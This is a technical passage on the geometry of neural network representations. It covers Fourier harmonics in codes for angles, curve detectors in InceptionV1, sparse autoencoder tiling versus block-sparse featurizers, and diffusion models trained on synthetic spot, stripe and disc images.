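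$$\sum_j s(\theta_i-\theta_j)\cos k\theta_j=\Big[\sum_d s(d)\cos kd\Big]\cos k\theta_i .$$

The right-hand side comes from writing $\theta_j$ as $\theta_i-d$ and expanding the cosine of the difference into a cosine term and a sine term. The sine terms cancel because differences of $+d$ and $-d$ give the same similarity. The result is the original wave multiplied by the constant in brackets, $\lambda_k$. A sine wave with the same $k$ has the same constant. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) includes a general proof for symmetric circulant matrices.

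The principal components are therefore sines and cosines, and they come in pairs. In the plane of pair $k$, the activation goes around a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/n}$ $k$ times for each full turn of the object. This is the code's $k$-th harmonic. A plot of only the second harmonic would put angles 180° apart at the same point, even if the first harmonic separated them.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, used this argument to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested this on 17 million words of Wikipedia and found that the gap between two months predicted, with an R² of 0.87,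 how often they appear together. Consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart in the first harmonic's plane and 66 degrees apart in the second's, close to the 30 and 60 degrees that exact symmetry would give, even though the symmetry in the text is only approximate.

Similar results hold for other factors. Karkada and colleagues show that on a range with two ends, such as historical years, the components are still waves, but they no longer come in matched pairs or complete a whole number of cycles. For points on a sphere, Storan and colleagues derive spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines, which come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. For free rotation, the simplest components are the entries of the rotation matrix. Their theorem allows each column to have a different weight, and when one weight is zero, the remaining six numbers are Zhou and colleagues'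 code, up to a fixed change of axes.

The same kind of symmetry also makes equal turns cover equal lengths along the loop. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that two activations whose angles differ by a small amount $d$ have a similarity of about $1-cd^2$. The squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their similarity, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2c}\,d$. Length along the loop is therefore proportional to the change in angle, which makes the code isometric to the angle, up to scale. Modell and colleagues prove this for factors of any shape, and their proof needs the similarity condition to hold only for nearby values.

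Images of a solid object need not have this symmetry. Those of Lederman and Toader's turning horse lacked it because they changed faster at some angles than at others. A network might even out these differences or preserve them. Finding some harmonics is weak evidence of symmetry, since a sum of enough sines and cosines can describe any closed loop. More specifically, symmetry implies that each principal component should contain only one harmonic and that the two components in each pair should have equal variance.

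### A layer of tuned units

Suppose a layer has 100 units that respond to an object's angle $\theta$. They share a tuning curve $f$, and their preferred angles $\phi_i$ are spaced 3.6 degrees apart, so unit $i$ responds with $f(\theta-\phi_i)$. When the object turns by 3.6 degrees, each unit takes on the response its neighbour had. The similarity of two activations therefore depends only on the difference between their angles, and the circulant argument applies.

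The simplest tuning curve is a cosine, which is highest at the preferred angle and equally far below zero at the opposite one. Since

$$\cos(\theta-\phi_i)=\cos\theta\cos\phi_i+\sin\theta\sin\phi_i ,$$

the whole activation is $\cos\theta$ times one fixed list of 100 numbers plus $\sin\theta$ times another. The two lists are perpendicular and both have length $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The activations therefore form an exact circle of radius 7.1 in a plane, and the other 98 dimensions are unused.

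Many networks replace negative outputs with zero, which changes the tuning curve to

$$\max(0,\cos x)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos x+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2x-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4x+\dots$$

The constant $1/\pi$ shifts the loop without changing its shape. Each remaining term contributes half the square of its coefficient to the variance, and the total variance per unit is $1/4-1/\pi^2$, or 0.149. The first harmonic contributes 0.125, about 84 percent, and the second contributes 0.0225, about 15 percent. There is no third harmonic, because the cut-off cosine is half of $\cos x$ plus half of $|\cos x|$, and $|\cos x|$ repeats every half-turn.

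A higher threshold makes the tuning narrower. If each unit subtracts 0.5 from the cosine before removing negative values, it responds only within 60 degrees of its preferred angle, and more of the variance moves into higher harmonics:

| Tuning curve | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine, negative values removed | 84% | 15% | 0 | 0.6% |
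| Cosine minus 0.5, negative values removed | 61% | 30% | 8% | 0.3% |

A single factor can therefore spread over many dimensions just because the units are narrowly tuned. A code for curve orientation in the image classifier InceptionV1 appears to spread in this way. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) measured shares of 59, 18 and 12 percent for its first three harmonics.

### What a weighted sum can compute

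The harmonics in a code determine what the next layer can compute from it with a weighted sum. In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) define a feature field as a function over a space of values. They prove that the geometry of that space's embedding among the activations fully determines which feature fields a linear map can compute.

If the code is an exact circle, a weighted sum can produce only a constant plus multiples of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. This is enough to calculate how far a car points to the left or right, but not to detect that the car is side-on to the camera in either direction, because that answer repeats every half-turn and needs the second harmonic. The cut-off cosine units provide the second harmonic, but no weighted sum of them repeats three times per turn.

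This can make linear probes misleading. Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to predict the angle in degrees, from −180 to 180, from activations that form a perfect circle without noise. The angle in degrees rises steadily around the circle and then drops by 360 at one point. The first harmonic accounts for $6/\pi^2$ of its variance, so the probe's R² is 0.61 even though the code contains the exact angle. Adding the second harmonic raises R² to 0.76, but because of the jump, no finite number of harmonics raises it to 1. Linear probes for $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ would each have an R² of 1 on the same activations.

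As a working hypothesis, Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend one-dimensional factors through many dimensions because they need such functions. A weighted sum can read a value between 0 and 1 from an arc in a plane, but to read the value's square and cube as well, the network needs a curve that bends into further dimensions.

Noise limits how useful weak harmonics are. In the cut-off cosine code, the fourth harmonic has about a twelfth of the first's amplitude, so a readout that depends on it needs weights about twelve times as large. Those weights amplify any noise in the units by the same factor.

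### Which unit is active, or what value it has

A layer can store an object's position in which unit is active or in the value of one unit's output. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators called these place-coding and rate-coding in their work on capsules, which are groups of units whose joint output describes one object or part. They expected position to shift from place-coding to rate-coding in higher layers, where each capsule covers more of the image.

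The number of units a place code needs grows quickly with the number of factors. Coding an object's position in a picture with 100 steps in each direction takes 10,000 units, although two values, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, could specify the same position. At a spacing of 10 degrees, a single angle takes 36 units, and free three-dimensional rotation takes roughly 15,000.

A place code can show two objects as two separate peaks of activity, whereas a single value for position would have to merge them. It also lets a weighted sum compute almost any function of position, because the weight on each unit can set the function's value at that unit's position. However, the units' ranges have to overlap. If exactly one unit is active at a time, the activations for any two positions are equally far apart, so the code doesn't show which positions are neighbours. With overlap, comparing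 the responses of neighbouring units can give a position more precisely than the spacing between them.

The tuned units show that the two forms lie on a continuum. Broad cosine tuning stores two values, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, while narrower tuning adds more harmonics and approaches a pure place code. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a compromise in how a language model represents character counts. Narrow tuning would make each count similar only to its neighbours, but this would take more dimensions than the model has. On a circle, the best approximation drops the weakest harmonics, which leaves ripples in the similarity between distant values, and the model's activations show such ripples.

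Fitting a probe at one value and testing it at others can distinguish a value code from a place code. With a value code, the same direction works over the whole range. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), probes on a language model's estimate of a bell curve's mean worked well only near the mean they were fitted at, as expected if the code is closer to a place code than a value code.

### Convolution and pooling

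A convolutional layer starts with a place code for position, because it uses the same filter $w$ at every location $p$ of the image $x$:

$$y(p)=\sum_q w(q)\,x(p+q).$$

If the image shifts by $t$, $x(p+q)$ becomes $x(p+q-t)$ and the output becomes $y(p-t)$, which is the same map shifted by $t$. This equivariance holds for any filter, trained or random, so finding it in a network is not evidence that the network learned anything about position.

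A convolutional layer turns a shift of the image into an exact shift of its output map only away from the edges, and only when the shift is a multiple of the layer's stride, the distance between neighbouring places where it applies the filter. With a stride of 2, shifting the image by two pixels moves the output by one place, while shifting it by one pixel can change the values in the map. *SVCCA* (2017) shows that if a set of images includes every shift, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, then the covariance matrix of the units in one channel (the map from one filter) is circulant. The channel's principal components are then waves across the grid, whatever the images show.

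Convolution doesn't guarantee this for rotation. When an image turns by 90 degrees, its vertical edges become horizontal, and a filter for vertical edges stops responding to them. The filter's map for the turned image is the map you would get by rotating the filter 90 degrees the other way, applying it to the original image, and then turning the result with the image. If the layer has copies of the filter at evenly spaced orientations, rotating the image by one step passes each filter's response to the next, as in the layer of tuned units. It also moves the response across the grid. Training may produce such a set of filters, but the architecture doesn't require it. Turning a solid object out of the picture plane is harder still to handle, because it brings new surfaces into view, and the response to those depends on what they look like.

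Pooling layers then make the grid coarser by replacing each small block of outputs with its average or maximum. A single bright pixel gives the same result anywhere within a block, so its exact position is lost. A wider object can keep its position. For example, a bar four pixels wide in a row averaged in blocks of two gives 1, 1, 0 when it lines up with the blocks. After a shift of one pixel it gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, and the weighted centre of these values has moved by exactly one pixel. The remaining information about fine position is now in the values instead of in which block is active.

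Five rounds of halving reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, with each cell 32 pixels wide. Many image classifiers then average each channel over the whole grid. Shifting an object only rearranges the numbers being averaged, so the 
averages don't depend on its position as long as it stays away from the frame's edge. They can still depend on the object's angle in the picture plane, because filters for different orientations are averaged separately.

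## Units and features tuned to the orientation of curves

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, contains something close to the idealised layer of tuned units. One of its early layers, mixed3b, has ten neurons that respond to curved edges, each most strongly to curves at a particular orientation. A curve is a short arc in a small region of the image, like the letter C. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, but a C faces the other way, so a curve's orientation ranges over the full 360 degrees.

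### The curve detectors

In 2020, Nick Cammarata and his collaborators set out to show that these neurons detect curves. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories, and its training did not directly reward finding curves. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, so someone looking casually at those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector.

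Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to each. The patches that produced the strongest responses contained curves of the right orientation. Weak responses were harder to interpret because many of the patches that produced them had no obvious curve. Patches with clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's total activity. Some of the remaining patches contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

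To measure tuning, the team rotated natural images and recorded the responses of all ten neurons at once. Each neuron's tuning curve was bell-shaped and centred on its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next one's began. The team then drew artificial arcs so they could set the orientation and radius exactly. The best drawings raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, and the neurons responded to arcs with a wide range of radii.

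The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift a response by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than the bell shapes suggest. There were two large gaps and some smaller ones where none of the ten neurons responded strongly. Other neurons in the layer, which the team called double curve detectors, respond to two very different orientations and partly fill these gaps.

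Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from InceptionV1's weights how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine into curve detectors. They tested their account by writing a short program that set the weights of an empty network by rule, without copying any from InceptionV1. The resulting neurons responded much like the original curve detectors across a range of radii and orientations, but were less tolerant of different colours and textures. The reconstruction is stronger evidence than a tuning curve because it shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the tuning.

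### Features in the gaps

A neuron that responds to two unrelated things may be a sign of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for those combinations. It rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and each coefficient $f_i(x)$ is zero or positive. Training pushes most of the coefficients to zero for any one input.

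In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of the network and repeated the drawn-curve experiment on the learned features. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single neuron responded to.

Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve detectors. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on the coefficients. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the researcher's choice of penalty partly determines which features appear. Gorton called the work a very early report and offered its results as examples, not as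 a systematic survey.

By 2024, the accepted view was that curve detectors each respond to a different range of orientations and together cover all 360 degrees, and that the SAE had revealed detectors that were not visible in individual neurons.

### Why sparse autoencoders tile a circle

Dividing a continuous range among many narrow features is called tiling, and it can lower an SAE's loss even when the data are as simple as a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs only on points on a circle in a plane. Two dimensions are enough to describe such points, yet the loss kept falling slightly as the number of directions grew from 4 to 8 to 24. In the larger SAEs, each direction was active on only a short arc.

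Part of the explanation is a short calculation. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients. Suppose that directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, at an angle $\alpha$ from one another, and that the SAE reconstructs every point exactly from the two nearest directions. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ past the first of them, the two coefficients add up to

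$$\frac{\sin(\alpha-\varphi)+\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha}=\frac{\cos(\varphi-\alpha/2)}{\cos(\alpha/2)} .$$

This sum is 1 when the point lies on a direction and is largest when the point is halfway between two directions. Its average is $\tan(\alpha/2)/(\alpha/2)$, with $\alpha$ in radians, which falls towards 1 as the directions get closer together.

Many SAEs limit the number of active directions instead of penalising the sum. If the limit allows only one direction for the circle, the error depends on how far the nearest direction is, and again more directions help:

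| Directions on the circle | Average sum of coefficients, exact reconstruction | Average squared error with one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

Either rule therefore favours many narrow features over a few shared ones. An SAE has a limited number of directions, and Michaud and his coauthors worried that it would use too many of them to divide a common manifold more finely, leaving fewer for rarer features. In one simulation with 100 million directions, a single such manifold took up so many that the SAE found only 3 million features.

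They also found that tiling stopped when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. In that case, the loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because an SAE keeps a feature narrow with a fixed threshold, and no single threshold gives narrow features at every radius. With a threshold of 0.9, a feature on the circle of radius 1 is active within 26 degrees of its direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it is never active.

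Michaud and colleagues consider the varying radius more realistic, and it seems to apply to curves, since a faint curve should produce a weaker response than a bold one. Yet Gorton's features do divide up orientation. The toy experiment may be too simple to show what an SAE does on a real layer, where it also has to separate curves from everything else in the image. When Michaud's team trained an SAE with 7,680 directions on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of the directions had a near-identical neighbour. This is what we would expect from tiling, but the team pointed out that the neighbours could also be plain duplicates.

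*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguished three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, one small group of directions reconstructs every point of the manifold. For a circle, the group needs enough directions to span a plane. In shattering, different points use almost entirely different directions. In dilution, the groups for different points overlap heavily, but no small group covers the whole manifold.

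To see when each occurs, they built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four of the shapes. The SAE captured the shapes best when it used about four directions per activation. Capture was worse with fewer directions, which shattered the shapes, and with more, which diluted them.

On a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same test showed dilution in every kind of SAE compared. For the years of a century, most SAEs learned some features that were active for every tenth year and others that marked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of one feature that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither feature shows that temperature forms a continuous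 curve.

### Blocks instead of single directions

In *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026), Thomas Fel and colleagues, including Cammarata, returned to the curve detectors. They proposed that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous manifold, and used a block-sparse featurizer to look for that manifold.

A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks. In the version that the team used for curves, the directions within a block have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. It processes an activation in three steps:

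1. For each block, it multiplies the activation by the block's directions and by one scaling factor shared by all blocks. A block of 16 directions gives 16 coordinates, which can be positive or negative.
2. It calculates the length of each block's list of coordinates, keeps a fixed number of blocks with the greatest lengths, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies the surviving coordinates by their directions and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.

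Training adjusts the directions to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. No one tells the featurizer which blocks should represent curves.

The second step removes the reason to tile. If a block's two directions span the plane of a circle of radius 1, the block's coordinates at angle $\theta$ are $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. These have length 1 at every angle, so selection treats all angles alike. A single SAE direction in the same plane has a coefficient of $\cos\theta$ at best, and zero for half the circle. A block also counts only once towards the limit on active blocks, however many of its coordinates are in use. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle that can switch on as one unit, and concludes that in theory this should reduce tiling.

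The length indicates how strongly the feature is present, as an SAE coefficient does, and the coordinates locate the activation on the manifold. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the axes within a block gives an equally good description. Fel's team therefore applied principal component analysis to each block's output before interpreting it.

They tested the method on artificial activations much like Bhalla's, with 128 known shapes. A single block explained 93 to 97 percent of the variance of the shape it matched, close to the best possible 99 percent, while a standard SAE reached about 53 percent even with as many directions as the shape needed. The artificial data followed the featurizer's assumption that activations are sums of points from a few low-dimensional shapes, so the test shows that the method works if that assumption holds.

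Using real activations from DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images, Fel and colleagues asked how many bits it takes to transmit an activation at a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because there are fewer items to identify. Picking 4 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 35 bits, while picking 8 single directions out of 2,000 takes about 72. The coordinates within each block take extra bits, so larger blocks are not always better. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. A shorter description suggests that the directions belong together, though *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) treats the richer structure only as something that the architecture permits.

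### One block for every orientation

For InceptionV1's curves, Fel's team gave the featurizer blocks of 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. They rotated drawn curves through a full turn, as Cammarata had done, and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. Its output traced a single closed loop. On a radial plot, the block appears as one connected region, while the neurons and SAE features form separate petals.

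They then split the loop into harmonics, the form that a code for an angle should take by symmetry. The first three harmonics carry 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, 89 percent in total, and take up six of the block's 16 dimensions.

Fel and his coauthors connect the second harmonic with curve neurons that respond alike to orientations 180 degrees apart. The connection is easy to make because any tuning curve that repeats every 180 degrees contains only even harmonics, but it doesn't establish that those neurons get their input from this loop.

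### What the null baseline rules out

Harmonics can describe any closed loop, so some variance in the second and third harmonics is weak evidence of structure. The featurizer might also have created that variance. *Structuring Sparsity* addresses both problems in an appendix by using a null baseline, an artificial input with no real structure beyond the first harmonic.

The team took the network's response to the swept curves and kept its first harmonic. They replaced everything else, 56 percent of the variance, with random noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same trained block. They also tried the first harmonic without the noise. The table gives each harmonic's share of the variance, and its last row gives the shares calculated for an idealised layer of tuned units.

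| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Output of the curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Null: first harmonic alone | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Null: first harmonic plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Evenly spaced bell-shaped units (calculated) | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |

The measured second and third harmonics are more than 300 times as large as noise would produce, and the block could not have created them either. It was active at every orientation, so it always applied the same linear function to its input, and a linear function cannot turn a pure first harmonic into a second harmonic. The higher harmonics therefore come from InceptionV1. The raw response has more of them than the block's output does, so the figures of 59, 18 and 12 percent make the network's code look closer to a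 plain circle than it is.

The baseline doesn't rule out tiling. Random noise isn't biased toward smooth variation, so almost any smooth loop other than a plain circle would beat it, including one produced by a layer of narrowly tuned units. If their tuning curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians, the $k$-th harmonic has variance proportional to $e^{-k^2\sigma^2}$. The last row of the table uses a standard deviation of 20 degrees, chosen to fit the raw response, and comes close to all four measured shares, so tiling neurons could have produced these harmonics without any further structure.

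### Does the network itself tile?

*Structuring Sparsity* treats the many separate SAE features as an artefact of the tool and not a property of the network. The first part of that claim has good support. The features changed with the penalty in Gorton's experiment and with the size of the SAE on Michaud's circle. Bhalla and colleagues compared differently built SAEs trained on the same language model. Individual features matched poorly between SAEs, but the coordinates that the features jointly gave to points on a manifold agreed closely. The boundaries between features therefore reveal little about the network.

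But the ten curve neurons also tile the range of orientations, and they were found without a featurizer. InceptionV1 has other families like this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in the preceding layer, mixed3a, that respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and coarse texture on the other. Their preferred orientations together span the full 360 degrees. Cells in the visual cortex similarly divide up the angles of edges, and place cells in the hippocampus divide up an animal's surroundings. A neuron in InceptionV1 resembles an SAE feature in that its output cannot be negative and is usually zero. The curve neurons are active at only about 10 percent of image positions. The argument for why SAEs tile may therefore partly apply to these neurons, although InceptionV1's training had no explicit penalty on activity.

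A single block that covers every orientation is weaker evidence against tiling than it seems. Ten neurons span at most ten dimensions, so a 16-dimensional block can hold all ten even if each is a separate detector. A block of four or six dimensions that did equally well would be more informative.

The tiling and manifold accounts largely describe the same activations, because the joint activity of overlapping tuned units forms a continuous loop. The manifold is that loop, and tiling describes how individual neurons cover it. The accounts differ substantively only over whether later layers treat each neuron as a detector for its own range of orientations or compute broad, smooth functions of orientation from the whole family.

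Switching off one neuron would not distinguish the continuous account from separate detectors. The neuron is silent for most orientations, so in both cases only curves near its preferred orientation would be affected. The weights of the next layer would be more useful evidence. If the curve neurons are arranged by preferred orientation, weights that vary slowly around the circle would favour the continuous account, while weights confined to one or two neighbouring neurons would favour separate detectors.

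An experimenter could test this directly by removing all but the first two harmonics from the activations while the network runs. The responses of later layers should barely change if those layers use only broad functions of orientation, but their tuning should blur if they depend on narrow detectors.

Measuring how evenly the activation moves around the loop would also help. With ten evenly spaced units that have the 20-degree tuning above, the activation would move about 1.7 times as far per degree midway between two preferred orientations as at one of them. This pattern would repeat every 36 degrees. Even movement would mean that other neurons fill in between the ten. The published harmonic shares are averages over the whole turn, so they cannot be used to tell whether the movement is even.

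The evidence is mixed. Gorton's features in the gaps favour the continuous account, because the SAE could find them only if the layer's activations already distinguished those orientations. The hand-built circuit favours separate detectors, at least for how the network first computes orientation, because it was assembled from individually tuned units and reproduced the natural responses. Neither result shows how later layers use the code.

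Fel and colleagues describe their analysis of the curve block as purely statistical. They did intervene in a different network, the image generator SDXL, where they held a block related to pretzels at various values while the network drew a pretzel. The pretzel's appearance changed with the value, which shows that a block can affect a network's output. An equivalent experiment on curves would test whether moving along the loop makes InceptionV1 respond as it would to a turned curve. The current evidence establishes that the orientation of curves forms a continuous loop in InceptionV1, but not that the network uses it as one.

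### Curves and whole objects

Curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond to the orientation of a local curve, which is different from the pose of a whole object. The network applies these neurons at each position in the image, so one photograph produces many curve orientations at once. For example, the rim of a mug seen from slightly above is an ellipse, which contains curves of every orientation. If the mug turns on the table, its handle moves, but the rim looks the same, so the curve neurons respond to it as before.

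Turning the whole picture by 30 degrees adds 30 degrees to the orientation of every curve. But a later layer would need information about how the object's curves are normally oriented to find the angle of rotation, since a tilted mug and an upright vase might have similar arcs. Rotation in depth has no such simple rule, because it changes each curve by a different amount.

The next layer, mixed4a, has neurons that respond to more than a local arc. Cammarata's team found one that at first seemed to be another detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so they thought it was better described as a detector for a tilted circle in three dimensions. Such a neuron carries some information about how an object is oriented relative to the camera, but only for round objects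 seen from a limited range of directions.

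## Small networks trained on images with known coordinates

InceptionV1 was trained on photographs in which nobody had controlled the curves, so it is hard to say which features of its training produced the loop for orientation. Researchers who generate every training image from chosen coordinates can test causes directly. For example, they can train two networks that differ only in whether their training images included certain positions. If only one network can draw an object at those positions, the missing images caused the other's failure.

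### A spot on a white square

In *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024) trained diffusion models to draw a dark, blurry spot on a white square of 32 by 32 pixels. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At each step, the network also received the spot's intended horizontal and vertical position, $x$ and $y$. Across the training images, the spot positions covered the square at spacings between 0.1 and 1 pixel.

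Away from the edges, these images meet Donoho and Grimes's condition for a smooth blob, so distance along the image manifold is proportional to how far the spot moves. To see whether the network forms a similar surface, the team recorded one layer's activations for 500 generated images. They reduced these to three dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Every model went through three phases as it trained:

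1. The activations had no clear structure. The model drew no spot, several spots, or one in the wrong place.
2. The activations formed a thin sheet, but with the positions scrambled across it. The model usually drew a single spot in the wrong place.
3. The positions fell into order on the sheet, and the spots landed where they should.

Models with more closely spaced training spots reached the third phase sooner. The network received $x$ and $y$ as inputs, so we would expect to find them in its activations. The more informative result is that a two-dimensional surface formed before the positions on it were in order. UMAP can distort distances, so the plots show which positions are neighbours but not whether the surface is isometric to the square.

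The team then spaced the spots 0.1 pixels apart horizontally and 1 pixel apart vertically. Finer spacing had sped up learning, so a network that learned the two coordinates separately should have learned $x$ faster. But the trained network generally placed spots more accurately in $y$, and the R² values for the two coordinates moved together. Liang and colleagues suggested that the network may encode the coordinates jointly. This evidence is weak, because two separate codes could develop at the same pace if they depend on the same layers.

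### Separate or joint codes

A flat sheet cannot settle the matter, since two separate lines at right angles also span a flat sheet. In a follow-up later that year, Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, let the spot leave one edge of the picture and re-enter at the opposite edge. Each coordinate then goes round a circle, and the images form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A network that codes $x$ and $y$ separately should produce activations like

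$$(\cos x,\ \sin x,\ \cos y,\ \sin y),$$

which take up four dimensions. An ordinary doughnut fits in three,

$$\big((2+\cos y)\cos x,\ (2+\cos y)\sin x,\ \sin y\big),$$

but its first two numbers depend on both coordinates.

The activations did form a torus, with an effective dimension of about seven. The ring that $x$ traces and the ring that $y$ traces lay in mostly perpendicular planes, as in the four-dimensional version. But the plane of the $y$ ring changed with $x$, and the planes for different values of $x$ were nearly perpendicular to one another, whereas in the four-dimensional version the plane is the same for every $x$. Liang and colleagues call this code "hyper-factorized" and compare the values of $x$ to overlapping categories.

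A joint place code, in which each unit responds only when the spot is near one location, would give the same test results. Moving the spot vertically at $x=5$ activates one column of units, and doing so at $x=20$ activates another, so the two planes are perpendicular. Moving it horizontally activates a row, which shares few units with either column, so that plane is nearly perpendicular to both. A convolutional layer's map of the spot is such a code. The test therefore rules out the ordinary doughnut but does not establish that the network codes $x$ and $y$ separately.

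### Gaps in the training positions

The network's output at positions missing from its training data is better evidence. Liang and colleagues tested this with pictures of a vertical stripe at $x$ crossing a horizontal stripe at $y$. They removed every picture in which either coordinate was between 13 and 19 from the training data. When they asked for a missing $x$ with a familiar $y$, the model usually put the horizontal stripe in the right place and the vertical stripe in the wrong place. This suggests that the model could combine coordinates it had seen but could not interpolate across a six-pixel gap in one of them.

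Once the training images included single stripes at every position, the model drew correct crossings throughout the gap. A model trained only on single stripes drew just one stripe. Single stripes also helped with spots. To reach 60 percent accuracy, a model trained on spots alone needed a number of images that grew with the square of the picture's width, but with stripes added, the number grew only in proportion to the width.

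The distinction between a missing value and a missing combination also helps explain an earlier result. In their first study, the team removed a block from the middle of the training positions. The model was only slightly less accurate inside the block when it covered about 10 percent of the square than when it covered 3.5 percent. Every $x$ and every $y$ in the block still appeared elsewhere in the training set, so the model only had to combine them.

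It would be natural to conclude that a network can combine coordinates whenever it represents them separately. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested this by giving separate units for $x$ and $y$ to a convolutional network that drew the spot in a single pass. The training set again left out a block of combinations. Although the two coordinates were separate from the start, the network failed inside the block and drew several spots. Its output for an unseen pair was approximately

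$$D(x,\bar y)+D(\bar x,y),$$

where $D$ is the network's drawing and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ stand for averages over the training inputs. In other words, it overlaid memorised pictures that had the right $x$ or the right $y$.

The team also measured how separate the coordinates remained at each layer. With $g=J^{T}J$, where $J$ now contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to $x$ and $y$, their score was

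$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two coordinates move the activation in perpendicular directions. It declined with depth, so later layers partly mixed coordinates that were separate in the input.

Training on single stripes also fixed this network, as did a penalty that pushed the picture-sized pattern for each coordinate value towards a simple form. Both changes made the network form stripes in its early layers, so that each coordinate had its own pattern across the picture. This changes the explanation of the 2024 result, because stripes cannot have worked just by separating $x$ from $y$ if they also helped a network whose inputs were already separate.

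### Removing noise from discs

The spot experiments do not show whether a network uses only the few directions in which its training images vary. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* with 100,000 images of a disc, each 80 by 80 pixels. Five factors varied: the disc's two position coordinates, its size, its brightness and the background's brightness.

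A small patch of this five-dimensional manifold is almost flat, so the best way to remove weak noise is to project the noisy image onto the tangent plane. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel adds a total squared error of $6400\sigma^2$. The projection reduces this error to $5\sigma^2$ because it keeps only the noise along the five tangent directions.

The team used a network without additive constants, whose output for a noisy image $y$ has the form

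$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k .$$

The patterns $e_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and $\lambda_k$ is the share of $e_k$ that the network keeps. Both depend on the image. For the discs, the best possible network keeps five patterns and discards the rest.

The trained network's top five patterns closely matched the tangent plane, but it also kept others, which looked like waves along the disc's edge and across the background. It kept more patterns as the noise became weaker. The manifold's curvature can't explain this increase, because weaker noise confines the problem to a smaller, flatter patch, where five patterns are enough. The extra patterns left more noise in the image than necessary.

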